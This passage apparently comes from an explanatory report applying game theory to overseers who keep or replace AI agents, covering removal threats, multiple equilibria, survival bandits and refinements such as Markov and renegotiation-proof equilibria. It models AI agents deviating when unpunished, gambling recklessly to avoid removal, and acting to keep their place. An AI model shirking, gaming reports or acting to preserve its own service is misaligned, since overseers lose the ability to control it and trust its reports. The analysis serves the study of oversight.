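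Liu's remedy is to let the overseer see whether a reform succeeded but not how hard the agent worked. In the equilibrium with reforms, the overseer then keeps only agents whose reforms succeed, and agents launch good reforms but not bad ones. Aligned agents choose an effort of 0.875 and misaligned agents choose 0.625. The overseer's average payoff from reforms rises to 0.225.

Seeing the effort as well can undo this. An overseer that saw an agent work hard would conclude that it was aligned and keep it even if the reform failed through bad luck, so the result would no longer affect the agent's future. With the same numbers, in one equilibrium only aligned agents with good reforms act, and the overseer gets 0.2. In others, every agent launches a reform, good or bad, with the same visible effort, and the overseer gets between −0.75 and 0. Seeing everything can still be worthwhile if finding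 an aligned agent matters enough to the overseer, because in the first equilibrium it can be certain that any agent that acts is aligned.

Even when the remedy works, the overseer removes agents that were right to leave a bad reform alone. These removals are the most fragile part of the remedy, because good and bad agents leave bad reforms alone equally often. The overseer therefore learns nothing from inaction, and in Liu's model the overseer is indifferent between keeping the agent and replacing it. If replacement had any cost, as in the base game, the overseer would keep the agent. Agents would then get the full R = 5 by doing nothing, while even an aligned agent with a good reform expects only about 2.06 from launching it, so all agents would stop reforming.

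The results must also appear before the overseer decides whether to replace the agent. Liu discusses local officials in China who launch reforms mainly to look progressive, and who usually move to another post within three years, before the effects are clear. A company that switches to a new AI model every few months may also replace each model before the effects of its work are clear.

### Caution and recklessness near removal

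Many overseers keep a running tally, such as a number of complaints or a customer's remaining patience, and remove an agent when the tally reaches a limit rather than after a single bad report. An agent close to the limit may take different risks from one with a good record. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse this with a "survival bandit", a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards. The rewards add to or reduce a budget, and the agent must stop when the budget reaches zero. The agent maximises expected total reward and has no separate preference for risk.

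In the main example, an AI assistant can ask the user for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. The budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation when it runs out. Suppose 10 points remain in the last round. Any loss beyond 10 makes no difference to the assistant, because it can't lose more than it has.

| Action | Possible results | Average result for the user | Average as the assistant counts it |
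|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant chooses the extreme one. A loss of 100 is no worse for the assistant than a loss of 20, and the extreme answer is less likely to end in a loss. Economists call this protection against large losses limited liability.

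When many rounds remain but few points are left, the assistant makes the opposite error. It keeps asking for more detail, which gains little but can't end the conversation. In the example, it switches from extreme answers to this caution as the number of rounds ahead rises from 100 to 200. With enough points, it chooses the moderate answer, because no likely run of losses would end the conversation.

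Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models a gambling problem with the same structure. Each model started with $1 and chose between a coin that always paid $1 and a coin that won or lost $10 with equal probability. The game ended if the money ran out. Over three rounds, starting with the risky coin gives an expected final sum of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for the safe one. The three reasoning models (OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the risky coin when told to take their time and the safe one when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning chose the safe coin. Over ten rounds, starting with the safe coin gives the higher expected sum, and all five models chose it.

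The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The prompt also told the models to act as rational players maximising their expected returns, so the test shows whether they could work out the best move, not whether they would gamble to stay in service. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right answer for ten rounds through a faulty calculation that ignored the limit on losses.

Penalising the disastrous result more heavily has no effect on an agent that already stands to lose everything. The researchers propose rewarding a safe alternative instead. In the example, a bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral result would make asking for detail more attractive than the extreme answer. The bonus is sure to work only if the safe action shares no possible results with the risky one. Asking for detail meets this condition, but the moderate answer doesn't, because it, like the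 extreme answer, can satisfy the user. The bonus therefore makes the assistant avoid the moderate answer too, even though the user would prefer it. An overseer that can only keep or remove the agent can't offer such a bonus.

The other remedy is to have the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more to lose from a gamble. This requires more computation, and planning too far ahead makes an agent with a small budget overcautious. The results also suggest giving the agent a larger budget, but then it can do more damage before the overseer removes it.

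### When good reports amount to good conduct

Suppose the agent chooses among several options. Option a gives it a payoff u(a) now and leads to removal with probability d(a), and a place in the next period is worth W. The agent chooses the option with the highest value of

u(a) − δd(a)W.

The larger W is, the more the choice depends on d(a). A strong threat therefore produces what the overseer wants if the overseer's preferred option also carries the lowest risk of removal. As in the incentive condition, the difference in risk must outweigh any immediate gain from another option.

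Reports can be very noisy and still meet this condition. In the base game, they miss half of all deviations, but complying is still safer. Reports fail to meet it when they rank the options differently from the overseer. The ticket count makes neglecting the checks safer than doing them. When the overseer seldom learns the results, the action it favours is safer for the agent than the right one. The assistant with 10 points left is ranking its options in the wrong order for the user if it goes by removal risk, which is 10% after a moderate answer, 5% after an extreme one and zero if it asks for detail.

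For the threat to produce what the overseer wants, the overseer's reports must cover everything valuable that the agent could sacrifice for a better report, and more harmful behaviour must carry a greater risk of removal. This is easiest to achieve in narrow work with results the overseer can check soon, such as a program that has to pass thorough tests the agent hasn't seen. If more harmful behaviour instead carries a lower risk of removal, giving the agent more reason to avoid removal makes its behaviour worse. An overseer whose agent follows instructions willingly may then do better without the threat.

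## Why can the same threat lead to several outcomes?

So far we have taken the removal rule as given and calculated how the agent would respond to it. But in the base game the overseer decides every period whether to apply the rule. Each replacement lowers its payoff by 0.1, so it will replace the agent only if it expects the new one to behave better. The outcome therefore depends on what the overseer and the agents expect of each other, and more than one combination of expectations can prove correct.

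### Three equilibria of the base game

The example values are the same as before, and the overseer still cares only about the current period.

In the strict equilibrium, every new agent complies, and the overseer removes any agent with a bad report. If the overseer kept such an agent by mistake, the agent would not comply from then on.

- An agent with a clean record complies because the incentive condition holds. Complying is worth 3.16 in total, and deviating once only about 2.42.
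- An agent that the overseer has kept after a bad report expects to lose its place next period whatever it does. Complying would cost it 0.4 and gain it nothing, so it deviates.
- The overseer gets 1 from keeping an agent with a clean record and 0.9 from replacing it, so it keeps the agent. An agent with a bad report would bring 0 and its replacement 0.9, so the overseer replaces it.

In the lax equilibrium, every agent always deviates, and the overseer never removes anyone because a replacement would deviate too. Kartik and colleagues discuss a similar equilibrium that Roger Myerson described in 2006. It requires the replacement cost to be large relative to the chance of finding a well-behaved politician. The base game has no well-behaved agents, so even a tiny replacement cost is enough to sustain the lax equilibrium.

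In the alternating equilibrium, every agent complies in odd-numbered periods and deviates in even-numbered ones. The overseer ignores reports about even periods. At the start of each odd period, it removes any agent with a bad report from an earlier odd period. If it kept such an agent by mistake, the agent would deviate in odd periods too.

- In an even period the overseer gets 0 from keeping any agent and −0.1 from replacing it, so it keeps them all. In an odd period its choices are the same as in the strict equilibrium.
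- In an even period nothing depends on the agent's report, so it deviates.
- In an odd period, a complying agent gets 0.6 now and 1 in the next period, and has a 90% chance of being in the same position two periods later. If X is the value of that position, X = 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.9X, which gives about 5.54. Deviating would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.5 × 5.54, or about 4.14, so the agent complies.

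| Equilibrium | Periods with compliance | Overseer's average payoff per period | New agent's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | All | 0.99 | 3.16 |
| Alternating | Half | 0.495 | 5.54 |
| Lax | None | 0 | 10 |

The alternation works only if all agents comply and deviate in the same calendar periods, regardless of when each one started. Suppose instead that each agent complied in its own first period and deviated in its second. The overseer would then replace every agent after one period, and an agent certain to be replaced would have no reason to comply in its first.

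The same construction also gives equilibria in which agents comply in one period out of three, one out of four, and so on down to one in 21, where the overseer's average payoff is only about 0.05. If agents comply less often than that, removal comes too late to deter them.

Alternation can work even where the strict equilibrium fails. When complying lowers the agent's payoff by 0.7, the threat can't make it comply in every period. But if the agent can deviate freely in even periods, its place is worth about 4.43. Deviating in an odd period would gain it 0.7 but lower its expected later payoff by about 1.43, so it complies in those periods.

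### Why the overseer carries out the threat

In the strict equilibrium, every agent complies, so the overseer knows that every bad report is a false alarm. It still removes the agent, because after a bad report the agent expects removal and would therefore deviate. The agent's expectation of removal and the overseer's expectation of deviation are each correct only because of the other.

The agent therefore has to know about its bad report. If the overseer kept its reviews private, or the agent had no memory of earlier periods, an agent with a bad report would go on complying like any other. The overseer would then get 1 by keeping the agent and only 0.9 by replacing it, so it would keep the agent, and the strict equilibrium would no longer hold.

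The equilibria are also hard to leave. Suppose a company in the lax equilibrium has a different manager each period, and one of them replaces an agent after a bad report. The new agent still expects later managers to be lax, so it deviates, and the strict manager loses 0.1 and gains nothing. In a company in the strict equilibrium, a manager who spares an agent after a bad report is left with an agent that deviates. Two companies with the same agent and the same power to remove it could therefore get opposite behaviour.

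### Voters who don't mind whom they elect

Economists first met this problem when studying elections. Barro did not say whether voters could commit to their limit on public spending. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, assumed that they could not, and that politicians would ignore any threat voters would not want to carry out when the time came.

Ferejohn also dropped Barro's assumption that everyone knows when a politician's career will end. Under that assumption, voters would refuse a politician his last term because he would have no re-election to lose. He would foresee this and do as he liked in the term before, so voters would refuse him that term too, and so on back to the first. Barro suggested that parties could remedy this by offering a later appointment in return for good conduct in the last term. Ferejohn instead assumed an unlimited horizon, which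 suits a party better than a person.

In Ferejohn's model, the incumbent observes the circumstances of his term, θ, and then chooses his effort. His performance is his effort multiplied by θ, and voters see only the performance. They re-elect him if it reaches a cut-off K. Reaching K takes an effort of K/θ, and more would gain him nothing, so he makes exactly that effort or none. He makes it if

φ(K/θ) ≤ δ(V_in − V_out),

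where φ is the cost of effort and V_in and V_out are the values of being in and out of office next term. If the cut-off is too high, he gives up and enjoys his last term. If it is too low, he keeps his office with little work.

Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, explain why voters would apply the cut-off. The incumbent's performance is already over when they vote, the challenger is identical to him, and nobody's later behaviour depends on whether voters apply the cut-off this time. Voters are therefore indifferent between the two and lose nothing by applying it.

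But this argument makes every other cut-off equally credible. Suppose that each unit of effort lowers the politician's payoff by 1, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, office is worth 1 a term, δ is 0.9, and ousted politicians never return. Constant cut-offs then give these results.

| Cut-off | Chance that the incumbent reaches it | Voters' average payoff per term |
|---|---|---|
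| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.43 | 64% | 0.27 |
| 0.73 | 21% | 0.15 |
| 0.9 or more | 0% | 0 |

Each row describes an equilibrium. Ferejohn selected the rule that was best for voters, but voters are indifferent, so they have no more reason to follow that rule than to follow a useless one.

He also miscalculated the best rule, concluding that the cut-off should stay constant. Gieczewski and Li point out that a high cut-off in later terms makes office less valuable now, which reduces effort now. The best rule therefore becomes more lenient over time. In the example, the best cut-off starts at about 0.59 and falls towards 0.40, while the incumbent's chance of re-election rises from 50% to about 68%.

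Ferejohn found that voters have less control when an ousted party returns as soon as its rival fails, because losing office then matters less. An overseer that switches back and forth between two AI agents has the same problem. With the base game's values, a compliant agent would lose 2.14 instead of 3.16 from being removed if it came back after its successor's first bad report.

In the base game, the overseer is indifferent in this way only if replacement is free (c = 0). If all agents then complied, it would get 1 from any agent, so it could just as well remove agents after every bad report or after one in four. It could even remove agents after good reports. All agents would then deviate, and the overseer would get 0 whether or not it followed this rule.

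Kartik and colleagues allow for a positive replacement cost to show that their results do not depend on such indifference. At c = 0.1, the absurd rule no longer holds, because the overseer would incur the cost without getting better behavior. Ferejohn's explanation of why voters carry out their threat also fails, since the overseer now needs a positive reason to replace anyone. But the strict, alternating and lax equilibria all remain. Indifference therefore adds equilibria, but mutual expectations can produce several without it.

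### When several overseers share one agent

Ferejohn's voters all want the same thing. He also found that voters lose all control of the incumbent when each cares only about their own share of what the government provides.

Suppose three departments share an AI agent, which stays in service if at least two of them are satisfied. Each department announces how many hours of work it requires. The agent serves the two that ask for the least and neglects the third, which would have done better to ask for less. This holds for any positive demands, so in equilibrium all three ask for nothing and the agent does nothing.

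If the departments instead agree to judge the agent by its total output, they regain the control a single overseer would have. The agreement doesn't have to be binding, because no department gains by breaking it when it votes. But the departments must all settle on the same measure, and Ferejohn leaves open how voters would do that.

### The folk theorem

Games played repeatedly normally have multiple equilibria. The general result is called the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who value future payoffs less than present ones.

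Let gᵢ(a) be player i's payoff in one period when the players choose the combination of actions a. The lowest payoff to which the others can hold player i, if player i responds as well as possible, is its minimax value:

mᵢ = min over the others' actions of [max over i's own actions of gᵢ(a)].

Let V be the set of all average payoffs that the players could reach by some mixture of actions, and let V* be the part of V in which every player gets more than its minimax value. For two players, the theorem states that

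for every v in V* there is a δ* < 1 such that, whenever δ* < δ < 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game gives the players average payoffs of v.

If the players are patient enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself if all the others worked against it.

In the equilibrium the proof constructs, the two players follow an agreed pattern of actions that yields v. If either deviates, each holds the other down to its minimax value for a fixed number of periods, and then they return to the pattern. Punishing may also hurt the punisher, but refusing only restarts the punishment and delays the return to the pattern.

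With three or more players, the theorem also requires V* to have as many dimensions as there are players, so that the players can reward whoever carries out a punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three players always receive identical payoffs. Each player's minimax value is 0, but no equilibrium gives them less than 1/4 on average, however patient they are.

The removal game meets only one of the theorem's main assumptions.

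| The theorem assumes | In the removal game |
|---|---|
| The game has no known last period | True |
| All players are sufficiently patient | The agent has δ = 0.9, and the overseer ignores the future |
| Players see what the others did | The overseer sees only noisy reports |
| The same players remain throughout | Removed agents leave for good |

The noisy reports matter least. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the theorem to players who see only a public outcome that depends partly on chance. Its central condition is that, for some combinations of actions, the outcomes show statistically which of any two players has deviated. This condition is not the main difficulty in the removal game, because everyone sees whether the overseer keeps or replaces an agent, and bad reports are more frequent after an agent deviates.

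An overseer that ignores the future changes the range of possible outcomes more. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies games in which some players stay forever and others play once. One-time players always choose what is best for them in that period, which leaves fewer possible equilibria. In one example, a player could hold its opponent to a payoff of −2, but only with an action that is always bad for itself. A one-time player never takes that action, so the opponent can count on at least 0.

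Similarly, the overseer won't give up 0.1 to replace an agent unless it recovers that amount in the same period. A patient overseer could have another reason to replace an agent. Suppose agents comply as long as the overseer has removed every agent with a bad report, but all of them deviate forever once it has spared one. The overseer would then give up 0.1 to preserve compliance worth about 1 in every later period, even if the agent it removed would have kept complying.

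Removing players also departs from the theorem's assumptions, because the theorem relies on rewarding and punishing the same players later. Kartik and colleagues think their mix of good and bad equilibria may remind readers of folk theorems, but they consider models of reputation a closer comparison, since the voters in their model are short-lived and may learn what kind of politician they have. Because the base game departs from the theorem's assumptions, the theorem proves nothing about that game at δ = 0.9. The evidence for the three equilibria is the checks above, and the theorem only makes it unsurprising that there are several.

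If the last period were known, the base game would have only the lax equilibrium. All agents would deviate in the last period, so the overseer would replace nobody at the start of it. Reports from the period before would then have no consequences, so agents would deviate in that period too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In the earlier example of a known retirement date, the agent deviated only in its last two periods, but that calculation assumed that the overseer would apply its rule to the end.

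This uniqueness may be fragile. Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that in a long two-player game with a known end, a small chance that a player is irrational can make the other outcomes possible again. Depending on what kind of irrationality the players suspect, the payoffs can come close to any in V*. They add that their result may still help to choose between equilibria if some kinds of irrationality are more plausible than others.

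### Does the theory still predict anything?

Rasmusen (1992) summarizes the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. This can be seen as a failure of the theory, because even an overseer that knew every parameter of the base game couldn't tell whether its agents would always comply, comply in one period out of 21, or never comply.

The theory still excludes some outcomes. In an equilibrium where the overseer never removes anyone, strategic agents never comply, since they can deviate without being removed. And because the reports are noisy, an overseer whose threat works must sometimes remove an agent that complied. If a company's agents have behaved well for years and it has never removed one, they probably behave well for some reason other than the threat.

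The more constructive reading is that the parameters determine which outcomes are possible, and shared expectations determine which one occurs. Kartik and colleagues interpret their own model this way, treating the choice of equilibrium as a matter of political norms. They warn that frequent replacement of officials can become a self-fulfilling norm that destroys the incentive to perform well. As evidence, they cite work by Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, who linked changes of politicians to the replacement of officials and to poor performance. That pattern fits the warning, but it could also arise because new officials lack experience.

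An announcement might change what the agents expect. Suppose an overseer in the lax equilibrium publishes the rule that any agent with a bad report will be replaced. The overseer isn't bound by this rule, but if the agents believe it, they comply, and the overseer then prefers to apply it, because it gets 0.9 from a replacement and 0 from an agent that no longer expects to stay. The announcement works only if the agents believe that some report will get them replaced. If they would keep complying whatever their record, the overseer would never want to replace them.

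Agents can also ignore the announcement, and they have a motive to, since the lax equilibrium is worth 10 to each of them and the strict one only 3.16. Announcements work more easily when both sides prefer the same equilibrium. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot and a person. In one equilibrium the robot cooks while the person pays for outside help with the rubbish, and each gets 1. In another they take out the rubbish together, and each gets 2. Even here, the researchers fix the robot's policy in advance and let the person respond to it, rather than relying on persuasion. An overseer that can only keep or remove its agent can't fix the agent's policy this way.

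The overseer also benefits from being believed whether or not it means what it announces, so an announcement alone gives the agents little reason to change their expectations. A visible record of removals is better evidence. But each of the first removals lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.1 and has no benefit until agents start to expect more removals, so a manager who cares only about the current period will leave them to a successor.

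## Which equilibrium refinements leave one outcome?

Economists have proposed several grounds for discarding some of a game's equilibria. If one of them justified discarding either the strict or the lax equilibrium, an overseer could predict its agents' behaviour without finding out what they expect. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) ranks several refinements by how much they let past events influence what players do next. Compliance in the strict equilibrium depends entirely on past reports, so that equilibrium is harder to defend under refinements that allow the past less influence.

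### Credible threats and small mistakes

Subgame perfection excludes only empty threats, so players' actions can still depend heavily on past play. It keeps the strict, alternating and lax equilibria, because in all three the players choose their best action even after someone has made a mistake. Changing the parameters doesn't eliminate the lax equilibrium either. Kartik and colleagues point out that if no politician is intrinsically good, universal shirking is an equilibrium for any parameters.

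One objection to subgame perfection is that it requires players to trust each other's rationality even after someone has plainly acted irrationally. An agent kept in service after a bad report has seen one overseer break the rule, yet it must expect the next overseer to follow it. In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed treating such events as slips, in which a player intends one action but takes another. Slips happen independently and with a small probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of games with such slips, as their probability shrinks to zero.

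Allowing for accidental deviations rules out empty threats, such as a threat to remove agents that would go on complying anyway. The overseer would sometimes have to carry out the threat, losing 0.1 with no benefit, so it stops removing agents.

Both the strict and the lax equilibrium pass this test, because nobody in either is close enough to indifferent for rare slips to change a decision. Suppose everyone slips 1% of the time. In the strict equilibrium, after a bad report, the overseer gets 0.01 from keeping the agent and 0.89 from replacing it, so the overseer still replaces the agent. For an agent with a clean record, complying is worth about 0.67 more than deviating, compared with 0.74 without slips. In the lax equilibrium, the overseer still loses 0.1 by replacing anyone, and the agent still loses 0.4 by complying.

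The assumption that slips are independent is doubtful for software, because a fault in a model may recur in every period and in every copy. If so, a bad report would be evidence of how the agent will behave later. But the overseer would then be uncertain which kind of agent is in service, and that is a different game.

The alternating equilibrium is easier to exclude. Kartik and colleagues consider only equilibria in which play depends solely on the incumbent's record and every politician responds to a given record in the same way, so play starts over after each replacement. The alternating equilibrium, in which agents comply only in odd-numbered periods, violates this restriction because the date is not part of an incumbent's record. The strict and lax equilibria both satisfy it.

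### Letting bygones be bygones

A much stronger refinement lets the past matter only where it affects future payoffs or options. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, make this precise by sorting histories into the largest possible groups. Two histories can share a group only if every player faces the same decision problem after both, provided the other players also ignore the difference. A Markov strategy prescribes the same behaviour after all histories in a group, and a Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies.

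In the base game, past reports don't affect anyone's future payoffs. Complying costs an agent with ten bad reports the same 0.4 as an agent with none. Under the Markov restriction, the overseer must therefore ignore the reports when it decides whom to keep. Agents then have no reason to comply, so they all deviate, and the overseer has no reason to pay for a replacement. Only the lax equilibrium survives, even if strategies can depend on the date, because the overseer would still have to ignore the reports.

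Maskin and Tirole's 2001 paper covers games in which players see each other's past actions. The agent still does not comply when its actions are hidden, because neither its past hidden actions nor the report affects future payoffs.

They defend the restriction partly because it often reduces many equilibria to a few and makes models easier to estimate. They also argue that Markov strategies are the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, that players should act the same way in situations with the same options and preferences, and that minor causes should have minor effects. Requiring simplicity rules out what they call "bootstrapping", in which each player responds to something only because the others do, as happens in the strict equilibrium.

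Ariel Rubinstein objected to a similar restriction in models of bargaining. If a player who is supposed to ask for 50% has asked for 60% in each of 17 rounds, the restriction still requires the other player to expect 50% in the next round. Similarly, in the base game, an overseer that saw 20 good reports in a row would still have to expect deviation in period 21, even though an agent that always deviates has about one chance in a million of producing that record.

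Maskin and Tirole are sympathetic, but they reply that such an overseer is really unsure of the agent's preferences. The Markov concept for games with that kind of uncertainty lets players learn from behaviour. The reply is fair, but it means that Markov perfection gives a clear answer here only because everyone is certain that all agents are alike.

Another difficulty is that a tiny change in payoffs can make past reports matter. Suppose each bad report adds 0.001 of paperwork to every later period in which the agent serves. Reports then affect payoffs, so the strict equilibrium formally qualifies as Markov. Maskin and Tirole answer that anyone who accepts that minor causes should have minor effects will keep only equilibria close to the Markov equilibria of the original game, and they show that such equilibria generally exist. This restores the lax outcome only for those who accept that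 principle.

### Overseers with short memories

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2012), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games*, defend Markov equilibria without assuming the conclusion. They add a small random amount to the payoff of each action, known only to the player choosing, and let at most one player respond to events in the distant past. Under these two conditions, only Markov equilibria survive. An equilibrium that survives some random additions of this kind is called purifiable.

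The base game shows why both assumptions are needed. Suppose each overseer sees only the latest report and replaces an agent after a bad one with probability 2/9. The agent is then indifferent between complying and deviating, since its place is worth 5 either way. New agents always comply, and incumbents comply 90% of the time whatever their record. The overseer gets 0.9 from keeping an agent and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 from replacing it, so it is willing to randomise. These strategies form an equilibrium with at least 90% compliance, even though each overseer sees only one report.

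Suppose the payoff an agent loses by complying varies slightly around 0.4 each period, by an amount only the agent knows. The agent is then almost never indifferent, so this amount decides whether it complies. New agents and incumbents face the same future, so they comply equally often. Replacing an agent therefore lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.1 without making compliance more likely, so the overseer stops replacing agents, and every agent deviates.

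A longer memory adds steps to the argument but doesn't change the result. Suppose overseers see the last 12 reports. A report that is 12 periods old will be out of sight by the next decision, so it can't affect what the agent expects from now on. The agent ignores it, and so does the current overseer. Once every overseer ignores reports that are 12 periods old, the same reasoning applies to those that are 11 periods old, and eventually to the latest one. The theorem by Bhaskar and colleagues assumes that players see all earlier moves. Overseers in the base game don't, but this argument also works with noisy reports.

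If overseers see the complete record, however, the strict equilibrium survives small variations in payoffs because no player in it is close to indifferent between actions. Bhaskar and colleagues think limited memory is natural when one side is a series of short-lived players, and they doubt that strategies based on the distant past would survive lapses of memory. Their argument fits a company whose managers rarely read old files, but it is weaker where software keeps the files, because the strict equilibrium requires only a permanent mark against any agent that has ever had a bad report.

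### Would the overseer forgive?

Farrell and Maskin doubt threats that hurt both sides, because even players who may respond to past behaviour might agree to overlook it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players can sustain cooperation by threatening never to cooperate again after anyone cheats. But if one of them did cheat, both could gain by talking it over and starting again, so players who believe cooperation is possible have little reason to give it up for good.

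Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its possible continuations is better for every player than another. After a bad report under the strict equilibrium, the players face the following choice.

| | The overseer replaces the agent | The overseer forgives the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer, this period | 0.9 | 1 |
| Incumbent, in total | 0 | 3.16 |
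| Replacement, in total | 3.16 | At most a later start |

The overseer and the incumbent both gain from forgiveness. If they can agree on it whenever both would gain, the threat disappears. The same is true of any equilibrium in which the overseer replaces an agent, because the overseer could save 0.1 by keeping the incumbent and treating it exactly as it would treat the newcomer. The lax equilibrium is the only one in which they have nothing to renegotiate.

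This result holds only if the replacement cost is positive. If replacement is free, the overseer gains nothing from forgiveness, and the strict equilibrium passes the test. It also passes if the replacement must agree to forgiveness, since forgiveness would delay or prevent its start. Farrell and Maskin's theory covers only two players, so it can't be used to decide whether the replacement's agreement is needed. An AI model that nobody has installed is unlikely to take part in the renegotiation, although the company that sells it might.

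Cooperation can survive renegotiation in some games. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that in almost any game between two sufficiently patient players, some weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for both. This works by using punishments that don't hurt the innocent player. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the cheater might have to cooperate for a while as the other player defects. The overseer in the base game has no such punishment, because removal lowers its payoff by 0.1.

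Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that the theory leaves out what happens after a player refuses an offer. A harmful punishment can survive if later play rewards the player who refuses to drop it and penalises the one who asked to drop it. They compare this to rewarding someone who rejects a bribe and exposes it. But their remedy can't help the overseer in the base game. An agent facing removal already gets 0, so it loses nothing by asking. An overseer that cares only about the current period gains nothing from a later reward, though a patient one might.

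A more practical obstacle to forgiveness is that the current overseer can't guarantee that its successors will also forgive the agent. A forgiven agent complies only if it expects them to disregard the bad report too. Deleting the report would remove this obstacle, so an organisation that wants to preserve its threat should stop managers from editing the records.

### Choosing what is better for everyone

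Economists often assume that players will avoid an equilibrium if another is better for all of them, so in practice they usually study the better one. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (2025), for example, notes an equilibrium in which agents always shirk and the principal never fires anyone, then studies equilibria in which agents exert effort.

This criterion, known as Pareto selection, doesn't rule out either compliance or deviation in the base game, because the overseer does better in the strict equilibrium and the agent does better in the lax one.

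It can still choose among equilibria in which agents comply. Under the softer rule described earlier, agents still comply even though only one bad report in four leads to removal. If a public lottery decides which reports count, the overseer's average rises from 0.99 to 0.9975 because it replaces fewer agents, and a new agent's expected total rises from 3.16 to 4.90. If only the overseer and the current agent matter, the softer rule is better than the strict one.

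Farrell and Maskin point out that using this criterion for repeated games seems to assume that players negotiate before they start. But if they can negotiate then, they can presumably negotiate again after a bad report, and the threat that supports the good equilibrium may not survive.

### A known last period

When everyone knows the last period in which the overseer will need an agent, backward induction leaves only the lax equilibrium, as the previous section explained. A known end changes the game, but the reasoning is the same as in subgame perfection. The result holds for any number of periods and any positive replacement cost.

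Selten made this kind of reasoning famous in 1978 with the chain-store paradox. A chain has a branch in each of 20 towns, and in one town after another a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it would share, and the rival enters. Fighting the 19th rival therefore can't deter the 20th, so the chain would share in that town too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Selten accepted the logic but still found it more convincing, as practical advice, to fight early rivals to deter later ones.

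Even with no last town, the chain may be unable to deter entry. Bhaskar and colleagues study a version with an endless series of rivals, each of which sees only what happened to the previous one. Some equilibria then deter entry with positive probability, because the chain is indifferent between fighting and sharing. Adding small private variations to the payoffs eliminates all of these equilibria, and every rival enters.

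In the removal game, the result depends on whether replacement is exactly free (c = 0). If it is, every agent still deviates in the last period, so the overseer gets 0 from any of them and loses nothing by removing an agent for a bad report from the period before. Agents can then comply in all but the last two periods, as in the earlier example of a known retirement date, but universal deviation is also an equilibrium.

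A replacement cost of 0.001 eliminates all this compliance, even over a thousand periods. This result is mathematically sound but hard to believe of real organisations. An overseer that ignores losses that small will behave as if replacement were free. The argument also depends on everyone knowing which period is last. If a contract has a nine-in-ten chance of renewal each month, there is no known last month from which to reason backwards.

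### What would it take to compare the risks?

Another approach selects the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what others will do. John Harsanyi and Selten developed risk dominance for this purpose, and it is simplest with two players who have two choices each. For each equilibrium, one works out what each player would lose by departing from it alone and multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

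The base game has far more than two strategies, so it has to be simplified first. Suppose an overseer who receives a bad report can only keep or replace the agent. Agents follow either the strict plan, complying until they have a bad report, or the lax plan, always deviating.

| Equilibrium | Overseer's loss from departing | New agent's loss from departing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.9 | 1.34 | 1.21 |
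| Lax | 0.1 | 2.11 | 0.21 |

Here the strict equilibrium is clearly risk-dominant. But if the overseer must choose its rule before it sees the report, its losses depend on how likely a bad report is, which is 10% under the strict plan and 50% under the lax one. The products become 0.12 for the strict equilibrium and 0.11 for the lax one, and raising the replacement cost from 0.1 to 0.12 makes the lax equilibrium risk-dominant. Which equilibrium is risk-dominant therefore depends on how one simplifies the game. Risk dominance is still a useful reminder that replacement costs matter even when they are too small to rule out the strict equilibrium.

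Global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, can produce a similar selection without assuming it. Each player receives a slightly inaccurate private signal about something that affects everyone's payoffs, so no player can be sure what the others believe. In many games, only one equilibrium then remains. With two players and two choices each, the remaining equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

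Using this method here would require uncertainty about something, such as the replacement cost. The possible values would have to include some at which the overseer, whatever it expected, would replace the agent, perhaps because a much better model had come out, and others at which it would never do so. Players would also need more reason to act strictly when they expected others to do so. Even then, every visible removal would reveal something about what earlier overseers knew, which could bring back multiple equilibria.

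### Selection in populations of AI agents

Evolutionary game theory studies which populations last when successful strategies spread, without assuming that players reason their way to an equilibrium. Hila (2026) uses it in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* because Nash equilibrium does not explain how people coordinate when several equilibria exist. The populations in that paper are people who use AI, not AI agents.

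In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) applies these ideas to a model economy of farms run by AI agents, half growing barley and half growing hops. A pair can brew beer only if both agree to trade. Each agent then divides its beer between giving it to humans and investing it in acquiring more farms. An agent that gives beer to humans grows more slowly, so selection works against generosity. Written principles, called a constitution, guide each agent, and agents can read each other's constitutions before they trade.

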